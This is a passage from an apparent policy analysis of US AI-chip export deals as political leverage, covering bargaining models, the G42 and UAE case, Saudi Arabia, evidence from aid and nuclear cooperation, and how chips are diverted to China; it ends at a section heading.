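The supplier has leverage only if it can withhold access. While a Malaysian company could order chips without a licence, Malaysia's outside option was as good as a deal (*o* = 10), so Washington could get nothing in return for chips. The licence requirement of November 2026 lowered that outside option, whatever the reason for it. When Washington dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, the law firm Steptoe (2025) had pointed out that the government could create negotiating leverage by first expanding licence requirements.

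A concession that the buyer wanted to make anyway costs it nothing. It is easy to obtain, but the access did not buy it.

### Trade dependence and political influence

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of trade as a source of power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He studied Nazi Germany's trade with central and southeastern Europe. A small country that trades mainly with one large partner gains a lot from the trade and cannot easily replace the partner, while the partner can easily replace it. The large country can therefore gain influence by threatening to stop trading. In the model, *a* is high and *o* is low. Germany paid some of these countries more than world prices, but Hirschman thought ordinary trade gave a large country power even without such subsidies.

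*Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988) uses bargaining theory to challenge this. A supplier in a strong position can use its advantage to make more money, for example by raising prices. It will get political concessions only if both sides prefer that exchange to a purely economic bargain, which unequal dependence does not guarantee. Hirschman later doubted that trade gave as much influence as his book had implied.

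For AI chips, commercial terms and political concessions both come out of the same 6 units. If Nvidia raises its prices so that access is worth only 6 to the buyer instead of 10, the most the buyer will concede politically falls from 6 to 2. Requiring the buyer to invest in American data centres has a similar effect. At the original price, an investment that costs the buyer 5 leaves only 1 for concessions to Washington over China. An investment that earns a good return costs the buyer less and leaves more room for concessions.

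By the same reasoning, access buys alignment most easily on matters that the supplier cares about much more than the buyer does. Suppose that excluding a Chinese telecoms company would cost the buyer 5 and is worth 3 to Washington. Both sides do better if the buyer keeps the company and pays 4 in money instead. If excluding it would cost the buyer 2 and is worth 6 to Washington, both can gain from a deal that exchanges access for exclusion.

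The 1988 model treats each country as a single bargainer. This fits chip sales imperfectly because Nvidia receives the payment, while the US government receives the political concessions. US officials may therefore press for a concession even when a higher price would be worth more to the United States as a whole.

### A second supplier

Now suppose a rival offers chips and services worth 9 and asks for concessions that cost the buyer 2. Refusing the American deal would leave the buyer with 7 instead of 4, so the most Washington can extract in concessions falls from 6 to 3. The rival can compete with worse chips by asking for less. China is the obvious rival, but an ally can also undercut Washington, as France did when it sold the Soviet news agency a computer that President Carter had blocked.

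If the two suppliers agree not to undercut each other, the buyer's outside option returns to 4 and the United States can again demand 6. The agreement is worth up to 3 units to the United States, which could use some of that gain to keep the other supplier in the agreement. American aid served this purpose in COCOM's early years. But each supplier has a reason to cheat. If the United States demands 6 and the rival 5, the buyer keeps 4 either way, so whichever supplier quietly asks for a little less wins the whole order.

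*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why some suppliers have no close rival. Many international networks grow around a few hubs, because newcomers prefer to connect where others already have. The paper's main example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange payments, which grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. A state with legal authority over a hub can gather information about its users, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It may also be able to cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) says that such a state gains a bargaining advantage.

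A government needs suitable institutions to control a hub on its territory. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, but the European Union had no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office and could control SWIFT only when its member states agreed unanimously. Countries that share control of the hubs may also have to work together.

This theory fits the history of chip controls well. The United States could restrict AI chips on its own, but it needed cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking machines.

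The theory fits chip sales less well once the chips are delivered. A bank needs SWIFT for every payment, but a chip buyer needs Nvidia mainly when it places an order. The theory fits rented computing better, because the operator can see who its customers are and cut them off at any time.

Farrell and Newman also warn that using this power weakens it. An American decision to cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers seems to have led Beijing to rethink its reliance on foreign chips. They see allies as the greater danger to American power, because allies control some of the hubs or could build alternatives. Steptoe expected that a series of one-off deals might push the EU and others to develop their own AI capabilities, or capabilities that the United States could not do without.

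Hirschman described a similar defence, the "supply effect", in which a state arranges its trade to make itself less vulnerable to other states. According to a column on interest.co.nz, current efforts to produce semiconductors at home and buy them from friendly countries are an example. In the model, these efforts gradually raise *o*.

### Leverage after delivery

The model so far treats a deal as a single exchange, but a buyer may receive its chips well before it has finished keeping its political promises. Suppose that chips worth 10 all arrive at once, and the buyer promises to keep Chinese equipment out for the next five years at a cost of 1 a year. The day after delivery, the buyer can break the promise, keep the chips and save 5.

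Supplying chips in instalments gives the buyer a reason to keep its promise. Suppose the supplier sends chips worth 2 at the end of each year in which the buyer complies, for five years. By breaking the promise, the buyer would save 1 but lose that year's instalment. Even if it could get something worth 0.8 elsewhere, its total gain would be 1.8, so it would do better to comply. Once the fifth and last instalment has arrived, the buyer no longer has this reason to comply.

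Raymond Vernon, who studied multinational companies at Harvard, described the same problem in 1971 as the "obsolescing bargain". His original cases were companies that extracted natural resources in developing countries. Before a mining company invests, it can choose between countries, so the host government offers good terms. Once it has invested in a mine, it cannot move the mine, and the government can raise taxes, add conditions or seize it (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004, *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*). Vernon thought host governments came to ask, "What have you done for me lately?" (quoted in Eden, 2000, *The realist adjusts the sails*).

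A shipment of chips to the Gulf is like the mine because Washington cannot easily get the chips back. Data centres that American companies run there are even more like the mine, because the host government has legal power over the site.

But Vernon's prediction often failed outside natural resources. According to Eden and colleagues, the political scientist Stephen Kobrin found in 1987 that manufacturers' bargains did not decay this way, particularly in high technology. A company that kept bringing new technology gave the host government a continuing reason to treat it well. A study of foreign companies in India between 1973 and 1985 found that companies with more advanced technology kept better terms over the long run. In Mexico, foreign carmakers gained bargaining power after they arrived, because local suppliers and customers came to depend on them.

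AI chips look more like these cases than like a copper mine. Steptoe read the rising yearly limits in the Diffusion Rule as a way to keep middle-tier countries at least twelve months, or one generation of chips, behind the leaders. If a generation lasts about a year, a buyer that wants to train leading models has to keep buying new chips, and it also needs repairs and software updates. A buyer that only wants to run a hospital's records system can use the same chips for years, so Washington's leverage over it will fade faster.

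A deal can also give the recipient a reason to return to the supplier. For instance, G42's permission to receive chips without a licence expires in April 2027 unless BIS extends it.

The studies that contradict Vernon mostly looked at commercial terms, such as how much of a subsidiary the foreign company kept. They are good evidence that a flow of new technology can protect a business arrangement, but weaker evidence that it can keep a government committed to a foreign policy.

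### Two promises that are hard to trust

Each side of an access deal has to trust the other to honour it. The buyer fears that once it has built data centres and changed its policies, Washington will cut off supplies or demand more. Washington, in turn, fears that the buyer will take the chips and secretly break its commitments.

A buyer that fears being cut off will concede less to Washington. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a cut-off, after which access would be worth only 2. The deal's expected value is then 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, and the largest concession the buyer will make falls from 6 to 4. A reputation for cutting partners off therefore weakens the supplier's leverage in every later negotiation. The fear is reasonable, since BIS can revoke a licence without notice, and Washington paused its technology memorandum with Britain over an unrelated trade dispute.

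The supplier's fear is greatest when a breach is hard to detect. Outsiders can see whether a telecoms company has replaced its Chinese equipment more easily than they can see who is using a data centre remotely. A cautious supplier will therefore ask for visible steps before it ships. According to Steptoe, a 2024 deal required G42 to add security measures and reduce its partnerships with Chinese technology companies. Even a visible step may not last, because a company can later revive a partnership it has ended.

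Delivering in instalments reduces the supplier's risk but increases the buyer's, since the buyer has to keep its promise before it knows whether the next shipment will come. Holding assets in each other's territory can make a deal more stable because it gives both sides something to lose, provided that neither invests much earlier than the other. Emirati investments in American data centres, for example, are subject to American law, as American data centres in the UAE are to Emirati law.

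Another answer is binding law. Many poorer countries have signed bilateral investment treaties, which let a foreign investor hold a government to its promises. Guzmán argues in *Bilateral Investment Treaties* that each country signs to gain an advantage over others in attracting investment, although the competition may leave poorer countries worse off as a group. According to Eden, Vernon thought that such treaties promised little and that governments could easily breach them. The published terms of the Gulf deals give the buyer even less protection.

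### Why a strong state may prefer separate allies

After the Second World War, the United States joined a collective alliance in Europe, NATO, but made separate alliances with South Korea, Taiwan and Japan. In *Powerplay*, the political scientist Victor Cha (2009) attributes the difference partly to Washington's wish to control its Asian allies. South Korea's Syngman Rhee and Taiwan's Chiang Kai-shek were firmly anti-communist, but American officials feared that either might drag the United States into a war on the Asian mainland. Japan was the region's only potential great power, and Washington wanted to shape its recovery.

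The result was a hub-and-spoke system, in which the United States had close ties with each ally and the allies had few with one another. In a 2016 talk, Cha described how Washington made each ally dependent on its help and then varied how much it gave. President Eisenhower, for example, held back a shipment of planes until Chiang promised to stop funding guerrillas in Burma.

Cha's later book, also called *Powerplay*, argues more generally that small states are better able to restrain a great power as a group, while a great power is better able to control small states by dealing with each one separately, because a committee requires consultation and patience and dilutes the great power's influence. The leaders of Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines all proposed some kind of Asian NATO, but Washington showed little interest. However, weaker states do not always want a group. When the American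 diplomat John Foster Dulles suggested including Japan in a group of maritime states, Australia, New Zealand and Japan preferred a bilateral tie between Japan and the United States.

Withholding planes from Chiang resembles withholding an instalment of chips, but Chiang was in a much weaker position than a chip buyer because he faced a far larger enemy and had no other protector. Washington also mainly wanted to stop him from doing something it could easily observe. Even so, Cha says that American attempts at control sometimes failed, so a threat to delay a data centre should achieve less than a threat to withhold military aid. The Gulf states also depend on American military support, which adds to Washington's leverage but makes it harder to tell whether the chips caused any political change.

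### The case for bargaining one by one

Separate deals let the supplier ask each buyer for the concessions that buyer can most easily make. Suppose one country would concede up to 6 units in return for access, and another up to 3. If both get the same terms, the supplier can ask each for 3, or ask for 6 and lose the second country, and it gets 6 in total either way. With separate deals it can get up to 9. It can also ask for different things, such as investment from a rich country or a crackdown on smuggling from a country with busy ports.

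Any partner with a say over the terms may limit these gains. Steptoe warned that small clubs of like-minded states would reduce Washington's leverage in bilateral trade talks. A government acting alone can also move faster than a group, as the Saudi agreements of November 2025 showed.

But to get 9, officials have to know how much each buyer values access and what alternatives it has. The Carnegie Endowment analysts doubted that officials could judge this reliably across many countries. Officials might ask for too little and trade advanced chips for larger foreign purchases of American soybeans, or ask for too much, get no deal and lose the market to China.

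Speed also depends on the number of deals. The Biden administration, for example, never reached a general agreement with the UAE. Four US departments (Commerce, Defense, Energy and State) can each vote to deny a licence or add conditions, and disputes can go up to the president. The Carnegie Endowment analysts thought that sending thousands of requests through this process without an overall policy was "a recipe for exporting nothing at all".

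### The case for common rules

If the main suppliers agree on what to refuse and to whom, a buyer cannot get a better alternative by playing one against another. Such agreement matters little for a chip that only American companies can supply, but a great deal for chipmaking machines. Allies' cooperation also matters after the sale. The Carnegie Endowment analysts noted that Japan and the Netherlands could decline to limit the servicing of machines already in China.

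Published rules can also make access more valuable to the buyer. In the earlier example, removing the fear of a cut-off would raise the expected value of the deal from 8 back to 10. A company planning a data centre could learn the requirements before spending money. Rules that one government can change alone offer only part of this benefit, as the US showed when it dropped the Diffusion Rule. If changes need other members' consent, the rules are harder to abandon suddenly, but also harder to update.

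The evidence is mixed on whether common rules cause less resentment than separate deals. Buyers who negotiate separately may suspect that a neighbour got better terms, and they often cannot check. But the United States published the terms of the Diffusion Rule, and Poland and Israel were still angry about where it placed them. Countries may resent published rules less if they help to write them, but COCOM's members had a vote and still complained about the extra items on the American list.

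Vernon argued for decades that conflicts between governments and multinational companies needed multilateral rules. Eden recounts that by 1998 Vernon had concluded that the world was not ready for a strong global agreement on such rules, and might never be.

A supplier can combine the two approaches by agreeing with other suppliers on what to refuse, which keeps *o* low, and negotiating separately with each buyer over *c*. COCOM came close to this in the 1980s, when the United States combined the shared list with separate offers to countries outside the group. For AI chips, Washington now has separate deals with buyers but no agreement among suppliers. The lack of an agreement matters little while American chips have no close rival, but it matters more as other countries' chips improve.

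## Whether access has changed what recipients do

The clearest evidence that access to American chips can change a recipient's behaviour comes from the Emirati company G42, which removed Chinese equipment and gave up Chinese investments in 2023 and 2024. It did so before the United States and the UAE had an AI agreement, and it faced the threat of punishment as well as the promise of chips. The larger favours that came later are harder to interpret because by then the UAE was helping the United States in a war against Iran and promising it very large investments, and a member of the UAE's ruling family had bought a stake in a company belonging to the US president's family.

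### How G42 left China

G42, founded in 2018, at first worked with both Chinese and American companies. It had extensive links to Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner ByteDance and the genetics firm BGI (Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment in UAE AI champion G42*). Huawei supplied its technology infrastructure. G42 also had agreements with Microsoft and OpenAI, and in 2020 it became the first Emirati company to announce an office in Israel (Fortune, 2023).

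In the summer of 2023 American officials told G42's executives that they would have to choose between the United States and China. Bartenstein, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *G42 Made Secret Pact with US to Divest from China Before Microsoft Deal*, describe talks led by BIS and approved by the White House's National Security Council. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed and the UAE's ambassador in Washington took part, so the talks involved the UAE's government as well as the company. G42 agreed to cut back its presence in China or face possible punishment, and in return was assured continued access to American technology, including Nvidia's chips.

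In December 2023 G42 announced that it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times, in remarks that Fortune quoted. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List. The committee's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024) cited G42's relationships with Huawei and BGI. By February G42 had sold its stakes in Chinese companies, and Gallagher welcomed the sale, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024). Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo visited the UAE in March, partly to discuss G42's progress.

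Microsoft announced its $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024. Microsoft received a minority stake and a board seat for its president, Brad Smith, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. Smith said Microsoft had "strong encouragement from the US government", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Invests $1.5 Billion in UAE's G42, Will Get Board Seat* (2024). The two companies also signed a binding assurance agreement on security and responsible use, which they developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments (Microsoft, 2024).

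G42 made its concessions before Microsoft invested, and Washington seems to have insisted on that order. According to *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from the Washington research institute FDD, the Biden administration blocked the investment until G42 had made several promises, including one to remove Huawei equipment from its networks. The chips took much longer, and Washington announced its approval of 35,000 for G42 only in November 2025, under a different president.

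Access probably caused this change. G42 had to remove equipment it was already using, at considerable cost according to one of Bloomberg's sources. Its spokesman said that the chance to work with Microsoft and OpenAI "clearly" required a move away from Chinese equipment and services. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, praised the Microsoft deal in June 2024 for pushing out Huawei. The company, the officials and the anonymous sources agree that G42 gave up Chinese technology in exchange for access to American technology, but they disagree about the pressure it faced. G42 denied that anyone threatened it with sanctions and said it had been aligning itself with American partners since 2022. If so, the 2023 talks may have sped up a change that had already begun.

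G42's separation from China may also have been less complete than it looked. Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, reportedly took over the fund that had held G42's Chinese stakes. That would have met a demand that G42 itself leave China, while keeping the investments among the sheikh's businesses. Months after the Microsoft deal, the chairmen of two House committees were still asking American intelligence agencies for a formal assessment of G42's ties to China's ruling party and army, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

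### Money before the framework of May 2025

In March 2025, after Sheikh Tahnoon visited Washington, the White House announced that the UAE would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. This was the UAE's main financial pledge, and it came two months before the AI framework, in which the United States promised chips. Permission to buy the chips came later still.

At this stage the UAE gave mostly money and assurances. Neither government announced a new Emirati break with Chinese companies comparable to G42's. With the full text secret, outside observers had little evidence for judging whether the framework changed Emirati policy towards China.

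### The war and the upgrade of July 2026

Emirati officials had lobbied for chips for years. After the United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, they approached the White House directly. They pointed to India, which had gained better trade treatment after becoming a major American defence partner in 2016. These details come from Wall Street Journal reporting cited in The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access to AI chips*.

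The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) openly presented the UAE's move to country group A:5 on 10 July as a reward. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) announced the upgrade "in recognition of" the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury. The Federal Register rule cites the country's "key role" in the operation but does not describe that role. BIS also noted that it keeps an officer in the UAE to watch for diversion.

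In this case the cooperation came before the access. The UAE may have helped partly because it hoped for a reward, and the chips it had already been promised may have made it more willing. But it had strong reasons of its own to help against Iran, and might well have done so without any Nvidia chips. The two countries have disputed three islands in the Gulf since 1971, and in January 2022 the Houthis, a Yemeni movement that Iran supports, attacked Abu Dhabi and killed three people.

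The $1 trillion of Emirati direct investment that BIS cited is hard to reconcile with official statistics. Japan, the largest foreign direct investor in the United States, had about $800 billion there at the end of 2024. The Emirati total probably includes pledges, or shares and property that statisticians do not count as direct investment.

Washington gave up some leverage with the upgrade. BIS expected the change to save only about 50 licence applications a year, but G42's applications had caused arguments within the administration over possible Chinese customers, and each argument had also been a chance to ask for something. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, that the new rule would leave no room for that debate.

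Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become an American company, with Americans owning most of it. G42 must become one to keep its status beyond April 2027 without a new application. This would be a much larger concession by the UAE than removing Huawei was. It would also be unusual evidence that access can change what a recipient does, since neither Iran nor the American bases in the UAE would give Abu Dhabi a reason to sell control of the company.

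### Rival explanations

The United States has had close military ties with the UAE for much longer than it has sold AI chips there. An American air force unit operates from Al Dhafra, a base near Abu Dhabi. The UAE recognised Israel in 2020 under the Abraham Accords, which the first Trump administration brokered, and became a Major Defense Partner of the United States in September 2024. These ties help explain why Washington trusted the UAE with chips. They also protected G42, because American diplomats warned in 2023 that blacklisting the company would be catastrophic for the relationship. But they cannot explain why G42 removed its Chinese equipment when it did, because American forces had been based in the country for years while Huawei was supplying the company.

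The Trump administration promised the UAE F-35 fighters when the UAE recognised Israel. Some American officials feared that China might learn the aircraft's secrets, according to the Middle East Institute, and the Biden administration wanted Huawei's equipment removed from the UAE's telecoms networks. The UAE suspended the talks in December 2021. Less than two years later, G42 gave up Huawei for American AI technology. This was a much smaller demand, since it concerned one company's systems rather than a national network. Still, the UAE was evidently willing to refuse a very valuable American weapon when it thought the conditions too heavy.

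Money explains the deals of 2025 better than it explains the events of 2023. The Trump administration made investment central to its agreements with all three Gulf states. But the BIS talks of 2023 were about China, and in the Microsoft deal the money went from the United States to the UAE.

The reported business links between Emirati investors and the president's family raise a different problem. Four days before Trump took office in January 2025, two of Sheikh Tahnoon's lieutenants signed a contract to invest $500 million in World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency company. An investment vehicle tied to the sheikh got 49% of the company. *How a 'spy sheikh' bought 49% of the Trump family's flagship crypto company* (Weiss, 2026) reports that both lieutenants also hold senior positions at G42. The Abu Dhabi investor MGX, which the July 2026 rule also favours, later invested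 $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token tied to the dollar.

World Liberty confirmed the sale but called any connection to chip decisions "100% false". The White House said there were no conflicts of interest because the president's children manage his assets in a trust. Trump told reporters he did not know about the investment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026).

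Democrats in Congress have not accepted these answers. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, they listed the investment alongside $1.4 billion in arms sales to the UAE in May 2025 and the approval of G42's chips that November. After the July upgrade, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, 2026). In an August letter, also published by the committee, she cited reported warnings about the technology from Commerce Department staff. In a separate letter, the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026) objected that the department had given no evidence that the risk of diversion had fallen. The dispute was ongoing in late November, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026).

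Public reports establish the timing and the overlap of people, but not that anyone exchanged chips for the investment. Private business also cannot explain G42's separation from China, which happened under President Biden. But if private business did influence the later decisions, Washington would have granted access for reasons unrelated to Emirati foreign policy, and those decisions would provide little evidence about whether access to chips leads countries to align with the United States.

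### The ties with China that the UAE kept

The UAE's military relationship with China has continued through each of these steps. Around 2020, after the UAE had refused Americans entry to part of a base in Abu Dhabi, American officials judged that Chinese soldiers were at the base. Two former officials described this assessment in Middle East Eye's *US intelligence assessed Chinese military was hosted at base in UAE*, but neither would explain how the Americans had reached it. It is not clear whether any Chinese soldiers remain. In 2021 the UAE reportedly stopped work on a Chinese military port near Abu Dhabi at Washington's request, but leaked American documents indicated that work had resumed about a year later. In 2024, the year of the Microsoft investment, Emirati and Chinese air forces trained together in Xinjiang, in western China.

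The port is a warning about visible concessions. The UAE made one, Washington noticed it, and the change apparently did not last.

A more serious allegation, reported by the Financial Times in October 2025, is that technology from G42 reached Huawei and that the Chinese army used it to extend the range of air-to-air missiles. American intelligence reportedly learned of this in 2022. Middle East Eye notes that the report cited two sources, and FDD described G42's involvement as unconfirmed. If the report is accurate, it shows why American officials were worried when they opened talks with G42. It does not show that G42 broke its promises, because G42 made them after the intelligence was gathered.

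Emirati telecoms companies have also continued to work with Huawei on their mobile networks. So the UAE removed Chinese equipment from the company that wanted American chips but left it in companies that did not need them. This is what one would expect if access caused the change, but the change was also narrow. If the UAE were abandoning China as a partner, it would presumably have started with its national phone network.

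### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia made fewer visible changes than the UAE and got the same number of chips. In May 2024 Amit Midha, who ran the state-owned industrial investor Alat, said it would divest from China if its partnerships there became a problem for the United States. In January 2025 Alat completed a $2 billion investment in the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. Humain reportedly assured Washington that it would not buy from Huawei, but it was a new company and had no old equipment to remove.

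Chinese technology remained welcome elsewhere in Saudi Arabia. Huawei opened a cloud computing centre in Riyadh in 2023, and in February 2025 the state oil company, Aramco, was running models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in one of its data centres. Saudi Arabia was hedging in a fairly ordinary way by using American chips alongside Chinese cloud services and models.

Saudi Arabia differs more sharply from the UAE on Israel. Trump wanted the kingdom to join the Abraham Accords, but when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington in November 2025, he said he first needed a clear path to a Palestinian state. He still got the AI agreement, and Trump said he would sell Saudi Arabia F-35s. The UAE had been promised the same jets for recognising Israel but had not received them. A former American official told Middle East Eye that the Saudis "might be a little better" than the Emiratis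 on loyalty, but there is little public evidence that either country is more loyal than the other.

Washington approved 35,000 chips each for the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain on the same day. If it had been rewarding countries in proportion to what they had done about China or Israel, G42 should have received more than Humain. That it approved equal numbers suggests that other considerations mattered more, such as investment or the wish to treat two rival neighbours alike. In July 2026, however, Washington upgraded only the UAE.

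### Evidence from aid, arms and reactors

Older kinds of favours, such as foreign aid, offer far more cases to study than access to chips does. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker, 2006) compared the American aid a country received while it held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council with the aid it received in other years, using data from 1946 to 2001. Ten of the Council's 15 seats are temporary, and each is held for a two-year term. Comparing each country with itself removes the effect of lasting features such as its size or a long friendship with Washington.

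Kuziemko and Werker found that American aid to a country rose by 59% when it joined the UN Security Council, and UN aid by 8%. For a typical developing country, the American increase was worth about $16 million a year, or $45 million in years when the Council was especially prominent in the news. The extra aid arrived around the time of a country's election to the Council and disappeared after its term ended. This is strong evidence that the United States pays more when it needs a country more. They did not measure whether the aid changed how recipients voted.

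*Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?* (Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele, 2008) examined 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 and found that American aid made recipients more likely to vote with the United States. The effect came mainly from grants and general budget support, which give a government money it can use freely. Access to chips is only loosely comparable to such aid, because the buyer pays for the chips and the benefit depends on years of construction.

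The evidence on military aid is less encouraging. In *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation* (2011), Patricia Sullivan, Brock Tessman and Xiaojun Li found that, with few exceptions, more military aid led to less cooperation with the United States between 1990 and 2004. Because aid and cooperation can each affect the other, they estimated both effects together. Countries that cooperated more also tended to receive less aid afterwards.

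The proposed explanation is reverse leverage. The United States gives military aid to countries it depends on for bases or regional security, and a government that knows it is needed can take the aid and still refuse requests. The UAE partly fits this description. American forces rely on Emirati bases, and American diplomats opposed blacklisting G42 to avoid losing the relationship. The statistical result is less certain than the one on Council seats, because military aid is not assigned by anything like a regular rotation, and Washington may send more of it to governments it expects to be difficult.

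Civil nuclear cooperation is the closest parallel to the supply of AI chips, since both involve complex technology with civilian and military uses. Matthew Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 bilateral nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, and found in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009) that suppliers favoured their allies and the enemies of their enemies. Recipients were therefore friendlier to their suppliers from the start, so simply comparing them with other countries would overestimate how much the agreements improved relations. The same mistake is easy to make when studying chip deals.

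*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. The United States supplied Iran, then a close partner under the Shah, with a research reactor that began operating in 1967, and Iran kept it after the 1979 revolution.

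In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller argues that nuclear power programmes rarely lead to weapons because they make a secret weapons effort easier to notice. They also make sanctions more damaging, because the country depends on foreign suppliers. His argument supports the idea that continuing supply can restrain a buyer, at least where the forbidden activity is specific and inspectors can look for it.

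The UAE made such a bargain in its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, when it gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, the two main routes to material for a bomb. The promise is legally binding and international inspectors can check it. But the UAE had already announced this policy in 2008, so the agreement may have written into law what it intended to do anyway.

### What UN votes can measure

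Many studies of alignment use votes in the UN General Assembly, because nearly every country votes there many times a year. The simplest measure is the share of votes on which a country agrees with the United States. This share can change with the mix of resolutions, even when nobody's views do. Suppose a country agrees with the United States on 8 of 10 human rights resolutions and 2 of 20 on the Middle East, for an overall score of 33%. If the next year it again agrees on 8 of 10 human rights resolutions, but the Assembly votes on 40 Middle East resolutions and it agrees on 4, its score falls to 24%.

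Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, developed a method that deals with this. They give each country *i* a position *θ* on a line in each year *t*, and treat its support for a resolution *v* as

*support* = *β<sub>v</sub>* × *θ<sub>it</sub>* + *chance*

Here *β* measures how sharply the resolution divides countries along the line. A country votes yes if its support is above one threshold, no if it is below another, and abstains in between. Some resolutions come before the Assembly every year with nearly the same wording. The method assumes that *β* and the thresholds stay the same for these resolutions, so a country that changes its vote on one must have changed its position on the line. The distance between a country's position and that of the United States is then a measure of alignment.

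That distance can also shrink because the United States changes its own position. In February 2025 it voted with Russia against a resolution on Ukraine that European countries supported. That vote brought the American position closer to that of countries that had abstained on such resolutions for years.

Another problem is that the UN General Assembly hardly ever votes on anything relevant to AI. In 2024 it adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI, both without a vote, so neither affects the estimates of countries' positions. Countries don't vote there on whether they will buy Huawei's equipment or let Chinese companies rent their data centres. G42 could remove every Chinese server it owned without changing the UAE's estimated position, which a series of votes on Gaza could change a lot. Data on equipment purchases, investments and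 export licences would be more useful, but governments and companies keep much of it secret.

### Learning from three Gulf deals

Three agreements are too few for this kind of statistics. If each Gulf state had an even chance of moving closer to Washington over two years without any chips, all three would do so one time in eight. The real probability would be higher, because the three states are neighbours and the same war affected all of them. Washington also chose partners that already hosted its forces, just as the nuclear suppliers Fuhrmann studied chose their friends. Qatar's deal dates only from November 2026, so it is too early to look for effects there.

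A detailed case can still support a conclusion about cause when the demand, what the recipient gave up and the timing are all known. G42's separation from China meets those conditions reasonably well. It supports the limited claim that a credible threat to withhold American technology can make a company that badly wants it give up Chinese suppliers. No comparable evidence shows that access has changed how a Gulf state deals with China's military, or how it votes.

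The UAE and the United States largely wanted the same thing on Iran, so Emirati help in the war is weak evidence that access to chips influenced the UAE. A better test of political alignment would be an issue on which the two countries want different things, such as whether the UAE would end its joint exercises with the Chinese air force or replace Huawei in its phone networks if Washington asked.

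## Whether separate deals can prevent diversion

An access deal binds buyers in one country, but diversion tends to run through whichever country checks least. Even if the UAE kept every promise it has made about its chips, Chinese companies might still get the same kinds of chips through Malaysia or Singapore. In November 2026 the United States tried to close some of these gaps with a general rule that applies whether or not a country has a deal. By then it had also approved licences to send more than 879,000 AI chips directly to China.

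### How chips and computing power reach China

The simplest way to divert chips is to resell them. A smuggler finds or sets up a company in a country where the chips need no licence, and the company orders servers for what it describes as a local data centre. It then resells them, often through other traders, so the manufacturer may know only the first buyer. Eventually a freight company takes the servers to China under a false description.

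Some smuggling starts in the United States. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100s and H200s. Workers in an American warehouse had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

Before delivery, sellers are meant to find out who owns the buyer, who will use the chips, and whether the buyer has a building with enough power to run them. After delivery, a BIS officer can visit the site and count the servers if the host government agrees. In 2025 BIS had one officer for the whole of Southeast Asia and Australia. It also has one in the UAE, where most of the chips are going to a few large sites.

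Inspectors can be fooled. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to an American server maker over the sale of about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia. The prosecutors alleged that many of the servers went on to China and that the group set out dummy servers for inspectors to count.

Location verification could make inspections less important. A trusted server sends the chip a message, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 2 milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 200 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server there. A smuggler can only delay the reply. In 2025, members of Congress proposed making location checks compulsory, and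 in December Nvidia said it had built optional software for them. The method cannot identify who is using the chip over a network.

A Chinese company can also buy through a foreign subsidiary or a local company that it secretly controls. Such a buyer needs a licence wherever it is located, so the seller has to work out who owns the customer. But a company register may list only local directors.

When customers rent remote access to chips, the chips stay where the seller sent them and customs officers have nothing to inspect. Much of the work of preventing diversion therefore falls to the data centre's operator, which loses business whenever it finds a problem. The operator knows who holds the account and who pays, but the account holder may be renting the capacity to someone else. Governments depend largely on what operators report.

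### Why a deal can move the problem next door

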